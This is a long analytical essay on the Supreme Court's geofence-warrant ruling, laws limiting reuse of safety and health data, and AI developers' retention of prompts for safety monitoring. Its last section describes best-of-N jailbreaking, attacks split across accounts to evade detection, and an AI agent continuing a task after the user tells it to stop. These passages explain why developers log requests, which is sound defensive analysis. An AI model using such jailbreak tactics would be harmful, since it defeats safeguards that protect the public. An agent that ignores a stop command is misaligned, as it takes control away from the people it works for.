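The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a reverse search, in which investigators start from a place, time or phrase and ask a data holder which people match it. Examples include matching ankle-monitor locations to crime scenes and using a geofence warrant, which orders a technology company to find the phones that were inside a boundary drawn on a map. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

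In May 2019 a man with a gun took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and video showed that he had apparently been talking on a phone as he approached, but police could not identify him. They obtained a warrant for data from Google's Location History, a service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres. The warrant set out three steps:

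1. Google would list the phones within 150 metres of the credit union from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it, without names. This produced 19 users.
2. The police would choose some of these users, and Google would supply two hours of their movements, including those outside the circle. The police chose nine.
3. The police would narrow the list again, and Google would name the remaining users. It named three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

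Chatrie's phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right afterward. A federal trial judge thought the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment, but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. A panel of the appeals court then held that there had been no search. The full court reheard the case and split seven to seven on that question.

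On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion rejected two arguments that matter for electronic monitoring. The first was that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. *Carpenter* had protected seven days of phone records and left shorter periods undecided, and the government wanted some number of hours to be exempt.

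Kagan replied that one trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer can reveal something private, even if it shows no pattern. She also wrote that Fourth Amendment protection has never depended on how much the government finds. An officer who opens a front door and sees only a rug has still searched the house. The court's leading wiretap case involved only 18 minutes of recordings.

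She next argued that a short request does little to restrain officials who can choose any two hours from a database of everyone's movements, because they can pick the hours that matter. This point applies closely to stored trails. She added that a grace period would be hard to administer. If the limit were six hours, an officer might ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

The government also relied on the third-party doctrine. It argued that Chatrie had chosen to give up his privacy by switching on Location History, which only about a third of Google's account holders had done. Kagan answered that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often it would record their location or that it might give the record to the government. More broadly,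 she wrote that people do not surrender their privacy by doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She reduced the role of the 1970s cases on bank records and dialled numbers without overruling them.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for a different reason. He treated the location record as Chatrie's property because Chatrie could view, edit and delete it, and Google called it his information in its terms. This theory would be hard to extend to ankle monitors. The state or its contractor keeps those records for its own purposes, and a person who tampers with a monitor risks jail.

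Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the ruling would not affect Chatrie's conviction, since the lower court would again admit the evidence on good-faith grounds, and that the procedure was obsolete. Google had moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025 and told the court that it could no longer answer such warrants. On the main question, Alito wrote that the police had looked at two hours around a public place and that Chatrie had chosen to share the data. He also asked why phone locations deserve more protection than bank records, which can show a person's donations, doctors and politics. Kagan answered that location is more revealing and less freely shared, but that distinction is not very clear. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but agreed with Alito that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had voluntarily disclosed.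 Justice Clarence Thomas was the third dissenter.

The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It left the lower court to consider whether there was probable cause at each step and whether the warrant gave the police too much freedom to choose among the users. It also left the good-faith question open and preserved the usual exception for emergencies. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have found at least the last two steps unconstitutional because no judge supervised the police's choices. The police had first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

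NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) agrees with Alito that the decision probably won't help Chatrie, but adds that many other apps still collect locations and that nobody yet knows whether police can write a valid geofence warrant. NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, a guide from the national association of defence lawyers, which litigated the case, lists other searches the ruling may affect, from number-plate cameras to searches of AI chats, but does not mention ankle monitors among them.

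### What is left of Govan

The two investigations were remarkably similar, and the police in Virginia took more precautions.

| | *Govan* | *Chatrie* |
|---|---|---|
| People in the database | People on monitors in Massachusetts | Google users with Location History on |
| Warrant | None | Yes, though its validity is disputed |
| First request | 20 minutes, several city blocks | One hour, within 150 metres |
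| First result | Five names | 19 users, without names |
| Further data | One hour for one man | Two hours for nine users, then three names |
| Was it a search? | No | Yes |

*Chatrie* seriously weakens Gaziano's argument based on the short duration of tracking. He had distinguished isolated journeys from patterns of activity, but Kagan refused to make constitutional protection depend on that distinction. He had also quoted a 2012 opinion in which Alito accepted short-term tracking on public streets, but Alito made a similar argument in *Chatrie* and lost. The Massachusetts rule allowing access to six hours of phone records without a warrant is now hard to defend, because Kagan's holding covers phone company records as well as Google's. Gaziano's reliance on the state constitution does not help, because a state constitution cannot protect people less than the Fourth Amendment does.

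Kagan's point about databases also applies to ankle monitors. They store a position as often as once a minute, twice as often as Location History did, and the detective in Boston could decide after the event which twenty minutes to look at. One important difference is that a monitoring database contains only people whom a court or agency has decided to track, while Kagan was troubled that phone records let the police look back at anyone, including people nobody had ever suspected. A monitoring database is also much smaller, and in principle an official has already given a reason for including each person.

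The argument from notice is stronger, but how strong may depend on the warning. Alito pointed out that Google had told users it could share their locations with law enforcement, but this did not persuade the majority. If Google's terms were not enough, a general warning about bail revocation looks weak, since it did not mention location data. San Francisco's warning is much stronger because a judge reads it aloud and specifically mentions police use of the data. Even that warning faces the old objection that a government should not be able to remove people's privacy just by announcing that it will watch them.

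The strongest remaining ground for warrantless sharing is that people under supervision can expect less privacy than others. Kagan was writing about ordinary phone users and did not discuss people on bail, probation or parole. Her opinion does not disturb the earlier cases that allow closer searches of convicted people, so *Thomas* and *Rosendary* are probably safer than *Govan*. Courts have repeatedly said that people awaiting trial keep more privacy than probationers. In a pretrial case, a court would have to decide whether the defendant's reduced expectation of privacy is still enough to make a detective's query a search.

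The Colorado ruling in *Campbell* is the most vulnerable because it relied on the third-party doctrine. If a phone user who switched on an optional service did not truly share his movements with Google, it is hard to see how someone who wore a device to stay out of jail shared his. A court could still reach the same result by relying on the wearer's status instead.

Even if the query counts as a search, police would not automatically need a warrant. In *Simon*, the Ninth Circuit had already assumed that sharing location data was a search and upheld it as reasonable. *Chatrie* therefore does little to weaken that ruling. But the ruling depended on individual hearings, explicit warnings and consent, so police in places without those safeguards would have a harder time relying on it.

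The change would matter more in Massachusetts. There, once a defendant proves that a search took place, the state must justify it if there was no warrant. In Govan's case, Gaziano followed the rule from *Norman* that a monitor must serve a purpose in the bail statute, and deterring crime in general is not one of them. If the same limit applied to the later query, prosecutors would struggle to connect an unrelated shooting to the protection of Govan's ex-wife. Because the court decided that the query was not a search, it did not have to ask whether the new purpose was lawful.

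If courts start to require warrants for crime-scene matching, they will face the question the Supreme Court left open in *Chatrie*. A detective with no suspect can show that a crime happened, but may have little evidence that anyone on a monitor was involved. Few robbers wear ankle monitors, whereas most carry phones, and the Virginia police in *Chatrie* could also tell the judge that the robber seemed to be using one.

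## Laws that barred safety and health data from other uses, 1970s to 2021

Most of the judges who ruled on ankle monitors had no statute limiting how the authorities could use the location data, so they relied on general ideas about privacy. Congress and federal agencies have written such limits for several other kinds of record. They usually did so because people supply less information when they expect officials to use it against them, which makes the records less useful for safety or health.

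### Pilots' reports and flight recorders

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report such errors, but many did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA has no power over pilots, and it removes names from the reports before sharing them.

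The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* bars the FAA from using these reports "or information derived therefrom" in any enforcement action. The programme excludes accidents and criminal offences. The words about derived information should stop an inspector from using a report to find other evidence for a case. The FAA can still act on a violation it discovers independently, but its policy is normally to waive the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days.

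The regulation sets no penalty for an FAA official who breaks it, and it doesn't seem to have needed one. NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity in about fifty years. NASA removes the names early, so it has little to hand over if somebody asks later.

Airlines also collect safety data automatically through flight-recorder programmes, which gather speeds, altitudes and control settings from routine flights. An airline can use the data to notice, for example, that its crews often descend too steeply at one airport. The FAA promised in its *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) not to use data from an approved programme in enforcement actions against the airline or its employees, except for "criminal or deliberate acts". In return, airlines had to give the FAA combined data from many flights. The protection was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026,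 under the same title, as section 13.401 of title 14. Under that section, an approved programme can include data that other rules already require an airline to record.

The promise covers only discipline by the FAA. A separate part of the Code of Federal Regulations lets the agency disclose protected voluntary safety information for a criminal investigation or prosecution, or to correct a continuing danger. Congress has also limited the public release of data from these programmes, and that limit now extends to the wider safety management systems that airlines run. But neither measure clearly binds a court in a private lawsuit. After a Comair jet crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, the airline tried to withhold its employees' voluntary safety reports from the victims' families. In 2008 a federal court refused to let it do so because Congress had not created a privilege for the reports.

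Cockpit voice recordings do have a rule for courts. Under section 1114 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, may not publish the recording. It must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports. Someone suing over the crash may want more than that, and section 1154 of the U.S. Code sets out what happens next:

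1. The judge examines the recording in private.
2. The judge decides whether the published transcript gives the party enough information for a fair trial, and whether the party needs the recording itself.
3. If the judge allows access, a protective order must limit the recording to that case and to the people who need it.
4. If the recording becomes evidence, the court must seal it.

Section 1154 has no penalty of its own, but someone who leaks a recording in breach of the protective order risks punishment for contempt of court. Congress wrote the first version in 1982 and has since widened it to cover video, recorders in trains and other surface vehicles, and single images from a video. The section also bars the use of the board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. The board applies that ban only to the report in which it gives the cause of the crash, so a jury can still hear its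 investigators' factual findings.

### Dangerous roads and truck drivers' logs

A state that wanted federal money to repair dangerous roads had to survey all its public roads and list the hazards. An injured driver's lawyer could use such a list to show that the government knew about the danger. States told the federal government in the 1970s that careful surveys would expose them to lawsuits over places they had not yet had time to fix. In 1987 Congress barred the use of the surveys as evidence.

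State courts read the ban narrowly. Some held that it applied only at trial, so lawyers could still demand the documents beforehand. Others held that it did not cover raw data an agency had gathered from elsewhere. Congress closed the first gap in 1991 and the second in 1995. Under the current text in the U.S. Code, *Discovery and admission as evidence of certain reports and surveys* (2023), the material "shall not be subject to discovery or admitted into evidence" in federal or state court. Congress renumbered the law from section 409 to section 407 in November 2021, though lawyers still often use the old number. The law has no exception for serious cases and no penalty, and judges enforce it by refusing the evidence.

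The Supreme Court considered the ban in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003; full text on FindLaw). Ignacio Guillen's wife died in a crash at an intersection in Washington State in July 1996. The county had already applied for federal money to improve the intersection, and the government approved the application three weeks after her death. The county refused to give Guillen's lawyers records of earlier accidents there. The sheriff had written accident reports for ordinary police work, but the public works department had collected copies for its funding application. The justices had three readings of the statute to choose from.

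| Who proposed the reading | Sheriff's own copy | Copy collected by public works |
|---|---|---|
| The county | Protected | Protected |
| The Guillen family | Available | Available |
| The federal government | Available | Protected |

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a unanimous court, adopted the federal government's reading. He reasoned that courts should read evidence bans narrowly because such bans impede the search for truth. The county's reading would have let an agency make any police report secret by collecting a copy of it. The family's reading would have made the 1995 amendment pointless. In Thomas's view, Congress did not mean to leave injured people worse off than if the funding programme had never existed. The court also held, contrary to Washington's highest court, that Congress had the power to impose the ban on state courts.

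This is a sensible compromise, because the ban excludes only evidence that the safety programme itself compiled. It is less generous to plaintiffs than it sounds, since someone has to find the original records and reconstruct the pattern. The Federal Highway Administration's *Protection of Data from Discovery & Admission into Evidence* points out that neither the ban nor a parallel one for newer safety reports stops anyone from suing.

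Truck drivers' electronic logs resemble ankle-monitor data more closely, because they record where a person's vehicle has been. Federal rules limit how long a driver may work without rest, and drivers could easily falsify paper logs of their hours. In 2012 Congress ordered regulators to require an electronic logging device connected to the engine. Many drivers feared that officials would use it for more than checking their hours. *Will enforcement use ELD data for purposes beyond hours of service?*, an article in the trucking magazine *Overdrive*, explains that an auditor could calculate the average speed between two recorded positions and issue a penalty for speeding.

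In section 31137 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Electronic logging devices and brake maintenance regulations*, Congress tried to bar other uses of data from these devices. The transportation secretary may use the data only to enforce motor carrier safety and related regulations, and must take "appropriate measures" to ensure that enforcement personnel use it only to check hours of service. The first limit is broader, since a safety regulation need not concern working hours. Police can read the device during a roadside inspection, and the section sets no penalty for an officer who then uses the data for something else.

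The section also leaves out most of the other people who might want the log, such as crash victims' lawyers or a detective with a warrant. It deals with employers only by requiring the secretary to ensure that nobody uses the device to harass drivers. That requirement had some effect. A federal appeals court had struck down an earlier logging rule in 2011 because the regulator had not properly considered harassment. FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), which made the devices compulsory, therefore included measures against harassment, and the same court upheld the rule in 2016.

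### Addiction treatment and hospital errors

Congress first protected addiction-treatment records in the early 1970s, when a patient who admitted using illegal drugs was also admitting a crime. Until 2020 the statute barred using these records "to initiate or substantiate any criminal charges against a patient" or to investigate the patient, unless a court allowed it.

The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of records*, is much broader. Without the patient's consent or a court order, nobody may use the records against the patient in any civil, criminal, administrative or legislative proceeding. The ban covers their use as evidence, in an agency's decision, in a police investigation or in a warrant application. It applies from the start of an investigation, includes testimony about the records and continues after the treatment ends.

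A judge can make an exception for good cause, such as a substantial risk of death or serious injury, but must weigh the need for the record against the harm to the patient, the patient's relationship with the doctor and the treatment service. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an order to investigate or prosecute a patient also requires an extremely serious crime, such as homicide, rape or kidnapping. Staff need no order to report a crime that a patient commits or threatens on the premises or against staff, but the regulations allow them to tell the police only about the incident and the patient's name, address and last known whereabouts. Staff may also report suspected child abuse, but the original treatment records stay protected in any case that follows.

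Congress strengthened the ban in the pandemic relief law of March 2020, which also made records easier to share. The law let patients give a single consent for all future uses of their records in treatment, payment and the running of health services. Whoever receives a record under that consent can pass it on under the ordinary health privacy rules. McDermott Will & Schulte's *COVID-19 Relief Law Includes Major Changes to Substance Use Disorder Confidentiality Law* (2020) describes the ban on use in legal proceedings as an additional protection that Congress coupled with the easier sharing. *SUD Patients' Confidentiality a Quiet Victim of the CARES Act*, an article in the drug-policy magazine Filter, argued that the change greatly loosened confidentiality and gave insurers and record-keeping companies what they had wanted for years.

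The ban on other uses of addiction treatment records applies to the record itself, so it still holds when a hospital or insurer receives a copy. But more copies mean more chances for misuse, and an investigator reading a general hospital file may not realise that a line in it came from an addiction clinic. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records* (2026) therefore limits the liability of investigators who misuse a record after taking reasonable care to check whether the rules applied. For others, Congress replaced a simple fine in 2020 with the penalties of general health privacy law, which run up to ten years in prison for the worst offences. It also forbade discrimination based on disclosed records in jobs, housing, health care and access to courts and benefits, which helps protect patients after someone learns of their treatment, when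 secrecy rules no longer can.

In 2005, Congress protected hospitals' analyses of their own mistakes. A hospital can send reports of errors to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies them and suggests improvements. Under section 299b-22 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, nobody can obtain this material through a subpoena or a freedom of information request, or use it as evidence in court or in disciplinary proceedings. The protection does not cover the patient's medical record, the bill or anything else the hospital keeps separately, even if the hospital sends a copy to the safety organisation. The Supreme Court made much the same distinction in *Guillen*.

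There are two exceptions for crime. A judge can allow the material into a criminal case after examining it in private and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. Someone who holds the material can also give it to the police without a judge's approval if that person reasonably believes the police need it, but a prosecutor would still need a judge's approval to use it in court. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable material when no exception applies faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per act, before adjustments for inflation. A hospital may not punish an employee for reporting an error in good faith.

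The privilege can keep reports from people with a legitimate reason to see them. In *Tinal v. Norton Healthcare* (2015), Tinal, an employee suing for discrimination, asked the hospital for records of medication errors, including any in which Tinal had caused a patient to receive too much oxycodone. The hospital claimed the privilege. Tinal argued that Congress had not meant it to block discrimination cases, but the text covers civil cases generally, with no exception for discrimination. An employee may therefore struggle to show that managers treated a colleague's similar error more leniently. Florida's highest court read the privilege narrowly in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), holding that a hospital could not use it to withhold incident records that state law required the hospital to keep.

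### The census in wartime

Census confidentiality has faced a harder test than any of these laws. Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, trace census confidentiality to officials who wanted businesses to answer honestly. Early in the twentieth century, federal antitrust investigators asked to see manufacturers' census returns. The census director refused, even when his superior ordered him to comply, and the president's cabinet supported the director. A 1909 law then restricted the use of census returns to statistical purposes, but only for returns from businesses.

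Individuals had to rely on President William Howard Taft's 1910 proclamation that the census had nothing to do with taxation, army service or law enforcement. During the First World War, officials used census answers to find and prosecute men who had not registered for the draft, and argued that the proclamation did not have the force of law. In the 1920s the Census Bureau regularly gave tax officials the ages of children so they could enforce a tax on employers of child labour. Congress extended the legal protection to individuals in 1929. The next year the attorney general upheld the bureau's right to refuse to give another agency a list of women in Rochester, New York, with their addresses and jobs.

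The legal protection for census answers lasted until World War II. In 1939 the Justice Department proposed sharing the answers with the FBI and military intelligence. The Census Bureau's director, William Lane Austin, resisted, and President Franklin Roosevelt agreed not to send the bill to Congress. After the 1940 election the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J.C. Capt, revived the proposal within days of his confirmation. The bill passed the Senate in August 1941 but stalled in a suspicious House committee until the United States entered the war.

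In March 1942 Congress added the provision to the Second War Powers Act. The provision let the commerce secretary give any census record to a government agency that asked for it in writing "for use in connection with the conduct of the war". It overrode "any other provision of law", a phrase that Congress later used to protect road surveys. The Census Bureau was the agency with the most to lose from the change, but Seltzer and Anderson found that it had helped to lobby for it, the Los Angeles Times (2007) reported.

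Anderson and Seltzer found references to at least 31 requests from other agencies in the first 96 days of the new access, 26 of them from the War Production Board, which managed industrial output. Many of the requests were for data about businesses, which seem to have accepted the disclosures as part of the war effort. In August 1943 the treasury secretary asked the Census Bureau for the names and addresses of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that the bureau supplied them within seven days. The Secret Service wanted the list because of a threat against Roosevelt, but the man who made the threat was already hospitalized with schizophrenia. According to Fordham University, the bureau also gave the FBI information about other people.

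All this was lawful at the time. The bureau had separately provided neighbourhood figures that helped the government round up Japanese Americans on the West Coast, and a director apologised for that in 2000. But the bureau denied for decades that it had released names, until Anderson and Seltzer found the correspondence in another office's files. A limit can therefore appear to have held only because nobody has found the records that show otherwise.

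The wartime provision lapsed in March 1947 and the old protection returned. In 1961, the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not protect the copies of census forms that the St. Regis Paper Company had kept, which investigators wanted for an antitrust case. Congress reversed the result the next year. In 1976, as Anderson recounts in a later history, Congress also removed most of the remaining authority to release data on individuals.

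Under the U.S. Census Bureau's *Title 13*, officials may use answers only for statistical purposes, and a copy that a household or business keeps is "immune from legal process". The U.S. Code's *Information as confidential; exception* (2024) lists the few other statutes that allow exceptions, and none creates a general exception for crime or national security. Employees swear to observe these limits, and a wrongful disclosure can bring five years in prison and a $5,000 fine, although the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) notes that a general federal law may allow larger fines. These rules are far stronger than those of 1940, but Congress could suspend them again while the bureau still holds the answers.

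### TraceTogether and COVIDSafe

During the COVID-19 pandemic, two governments introduced similar phone apps within weeks of each other but protected the data in different ways. Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020. Phones running the app exchanged coded signals over Bluetooth, and each phone kept a 25-day record of the others it had been near. If a user tested positive, health officials could decode the record and warn the user's contacts. The government later gave out small devices that did the same thing.

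The government told users it would use the data only for contact tracing, and Vivian Balakrishnan, the responsible minister, repeated this in June 2020. But on 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a junior minister for home affairs, told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The Criminal Procedure Code already let the police order people to hand over material relevant to a case, and it made no exception for the app. By then more than three-quarters of residents had the app or the device. On 5 January Balakrishnan told Parliament that he had not thought of the code when he gave the assurance, and that the police had used the power once, in a murder case.

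This is a clear example of function creep in Koops's sense. No one had proposed or debated making TraceTogether a police tool. It became one because an older, general power covered any stored data, and a minister's promise could not change that.

Parliament passed a law in February 2021 that overrode the code. Officials could use the data only for contact tracing, except in cases involving seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping, serious sexual offences and drug trafficking that carried the death penalty. Misuse could bring up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars. Ministers argued that the public would not forgive the police for ignoring evidence that could save a life or catch a murderer. A legislature could reasonably accept that argument, but the government had told people when they signed up that it would not use their data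 this way.

Australia launched its contact-tracing app, COVIDSafe, in April 2020. The health minister issued binding restrictions on the use of its data the day before, and Parliament turned them into a statute in May. It became a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to collect, use or disclose the app's data for anything except contact tracing and a few closely related purposes, such as running the system or prosecuting people who broke these rules. The statute overrode other laws, so even a warrant in a murder case would not give the police access. Employers and shops could not require people to use the app. Phones deleted their contact records after 21 days, and the government had to delete the central store once it no longer needed the system.

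The office of the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, which oversees Australia's spy agencies, reported in November 2020 that the agencies had picked up some of the app's data while lawfully collecting other information. It found no evidence that they had decrypted, accessed or used the data. The statute required an agency to delete data collected this way as soon as practicable after noticing it. The privacy commissioner, who had to report on the app every six months, announced no cases of police use.

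COVIDSafe was a weak test, however, because there was so little data to misuse. Nearly eight million people registered, but fewer than 800 uploaded their contacts. In two years the app found 17 close contacts whom human tracers had missed, and the government shut it down in August 2022.

Western Australia provides better evidence, because police there wanted this kind of data and took it when the law allowed. People used an app called SafeWA to scan a code when they entered shops and restaurants. The state had told them that the records were for contact tracing, but no statute barred police from obtaining them. Police obtained records in two investigations, one into a murder. The premier asked them to stop, but the police commissioner declined, so the state parliament banned the practice in June 2021.

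### What the limits that held had in common

The table compares the laws as they now stand, or as they stood when the pandemic apps closed.

| Data | Main exceptions | Penalty for misuse | How the limit fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to NASA | Accidents, crimes | None | No known exposure of a reporter |
| Airline flight-recorder programmes | Criminal or deliberate acts | None | Still in force, but binds only the FAA |
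| Cockpit recordings | Judge finds a fair trial requires them | Contempt of court | Congress widened it |
| Road-hazard surveys | None, but originals stay available | None | Courts narrowed it; Congress repaired it; upheld in 2003 |
| Truck drivers' logs | Roadside inspections | None | Still in force, with many uses unregulated |
| Addiction treatment | Consent, court order, some reports of crime | Fines, prison | Stronger in court since 2020, looser in health care |
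| Hospital error reports | Criminal cases, voluntary reports to police | Up to $10,000 per act | Courts disagree about its scope |
| Census answers | A few named statutes | Fines, prison | Suspended 1942–47, later strengthened |
| TraceTogether | Seven categories of serious crime | Fines, prison | Promise failed; law followed |
| COVIDSafe | Running the system, enforcing the law | Fines, prison | No known misuse, but little data |

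The size of the penalty does not explain how well these laws worked. Road surveys have stayed out of court for decades under a law with no penalty, because a lawyer who wants to use a survey has to ask a judge, who can refuse. Criminal penalties matter more when misuse would be hidden inside a police force or a statistics office, but they cannot prevent a use that the legislature has made lawful.

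The limits that held were already binding law when the first serious request was made, and they applied to the people most likely to make one. Taft's proclamation and Singapore's assurance were sincere enough, but the officials who made them did not control other agencies' powers. Pilots feared the FAA itself, so the agency could address that fear with a regulation limiting its own actions, but it had no such power over the families' lawyers after the Lexington crash.

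Most of these limits also left investigators another way to get the facts. After *Guillen*, a lawyer can still get accident reports from the sheriff, and a patient who sues a hospital can still get the medical record. Such alternatives make a ban easier to defend when a sympathetic case arises. Where no other source exists, legislatures have tended to add an exception for the gravest crimes. The addiction-records law requires a court order, while Singapore's law instead named the crimes in advance, much as New Mexico later did for ankle monitors.

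A limit on reusing data also needs someone with a continuing reason to defend it. The FAA and the Census Bureau had their own interest in keeping their promises to the people who supplied their data, because pilots can stop reporting and businesses can give the census careless answers. When courts found gaps in the road and census laws, those who depended on the data persuaded Congress to close them. People on ankle monitors lack this leverage because they risk jail if they withhold their location, so an agency can share it with the police without losing any data.

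## What AI developers keep for safety and what else they do with it, 2020 to 2026

Companies that buy AI services can refuse to send their data, just as pilots could stop filing reports if they distrusted the FAA. Some companies did refuse in 2026, after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, began requiring that a copy be stored of everything business customers sent to its most capable models. Within three months, after customers objected, Anthropic offered them alternatives. It did not offer these to people who used the same models through personal accounts.

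### Why developers store requests

A developer can check a request without storing it. A classifier scores the prompt as it arrives, the model answers or refuses, and the developer discards the prompt and the response. This can catch a request that is dangerous by itself, but it can miss attacks that look harmless until someone compares many requests.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Suppose the safeguards wrongly let through one version in 200. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^N, or about 92 percent for 500 attempts. A developer that retains the requests can notice that the prompts are nearly identical and block the account after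 20, when the attacker's chance of success is still below 10 percent. It could not detect this pattern if it discarded each request. In practice similar prompts tend to fail together, so the chance of success over 500 attempts would probably be lower than 92 percent, but blocking the account early would still reduce it.

Other attackers vary their requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. The attacker can also split them between several accounts. Stolen passwords cause a similar problem, because a thief's requests may look unusual only when compared with the real customer's. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds a danger from the AI system itself, such as an agent that continues a task after the user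 tells it to stop.

Some of this does not require storing full text. For example, a program could count near-identical prompts by comparing their numerical fingerprints. But a reviewer deciding whether twenty questions about a company's network add up to an attack has to read them, and an investigator who discovers a new method of attack will want to search for earlier uses of it. These are strong reasons to store some text for a while, but they do not settle how long to keep it or who should hold it. Anthropic gives no reason on its page for choosing 30 days. If an attacker spread the work evenly over three months, the log would never hold more than a third of it at once. The question of who should hold the text became the main dispute in 2026.

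### Retention periods

In 2020, OpenAI began selling access to its models through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the models. In March 2023, it stopped training its models on API data unless the customer agreed, and set a standard retention period of 30 days for that data. OpenAI's developer documentation still listed 30 days as the default in November 2026. The company's "abuse monitoring logs" can contain prompts, responses and classifier results. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it considers this reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

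OpenAI may also store a second copy of the same text to run a feature. If a customer's software uses stored conversation threads, for example, OpenAI deletes the safety log after 30 days but keeps the thread until the customer deletes it. OpenAI can therefore have a copy of what someone wrote for longer than 30 days.

In 2025, Anthropic asked people with personal accounts whether it could train models on their conversations (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). It extended retention from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to accept the new terms and choose. The change did not apply to business accounts.

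Developers revise these policies often, so the table dates each one.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Exceptions | Policy date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, personal account, training allowed | Five years | Flagged: up to two years for text, seven for classifier scores | 2025 |
| Claude, personal account, training refused | 30 days | Flagged: as above | 2025 |
| Claude's most capable models, business account | At least 30 days | Longer for safety or legal reasons; some customers exempt | November 2026 |
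| ChatGPT, personal account | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons | 2025 |
| OpenAI API, default safety log | Up to 30 days | Longer to prevent harm or obey the law | November 2026 |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention | Not stored | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse | November 2026 |
| Google's Gemini app, personal account | 18 months by default | Up to three years if a human reviewer has seen them | 2025 |
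| Google's Gemini API, safety log | 55 days | Staff may read flagged exchanges | 2025 |

When a user has refused to let their conversations be used for training, developers generally keep a flagged conversation longer than an unflagged one, even if the flag is a mistake. Under its 2025 retention periods, Anthropic can also keep a flagged conversation's score five years longer than its text. For example, the invented novelist's questions about a pharmacy warehouse scored 0.71 for planning a theft. After two years, Anthropic could still have that score but no longer have the chapters that explained it. Without those chapters, someone who found the score would have less reason to doubt it than the original reviewer did.

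Zero data retention also has limits. Anthropic says that under these agreements it does not store the content of prompts or outputs, but it temporarily keeps some metadata and coded fingerprints of prompts if the customer turns on a feature for reusing earlier work. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advised buyers to ask whether "zero data retention" covers metadata and safety signals as well as text.

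### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model, described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 had safeguards that passed requests on some dangerous topics to a weaker model. These safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

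Anthropic also required 30-day retention of all prompts and outputs from models of this class, including those that customers reached through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It said it would not train new Claude models on the retained data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. It promised to log all human access to the data and to delete the data after 30 days "in almost all cases".

The rule mainly affected businesses that had negotiated zero data retention, because Anthropic already kept conversations from personal accounts. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that using one of the new models overrode such an agreement for that traffic, with no opt-out. A business could keep zero retention only by using older models.

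By default, no Anthropic staff could read the retained conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log that they could not alter recorded each access. Data that customers sent through Amazon's or Google's standard AI services stayed in those companies' clouds. These controls make casual browsing harder and leave evidence of it, but they limit who reads the data more than how the company may later decide to use it.

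By late July, Anthropic had retitled and edited its support page, which in June was called *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*.

| Subject | 10 June | 26 July |
|---|---|---|
| Why Anthropic keeps business data for 30 days | "for trust and safety purposes" | "to support our safety work" |
| Why the rule does not affect personal accounts | Anthropic already keeps inputs and outputs "for safety purposes" | Anthropic already keeps inputs and outputs |

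"Trust and safety" usually means enforcing a service's rules against fraud, abuse and the like. At a company that studies how AI systems behave, "safety work" could also include research, so the new phrase is arguably broader. But the June page had already described the retention as "part of our safety work" one sentence earlier, and an editor may have just repeated the phrase. The edit about personal accounts may have corrected a mistake, since Anthropic keeps some of those conversations for five years partly to improve its products. The new wording doesn't prove that Anthropic changed its practice, and neither version withdraws the promise from the launch.

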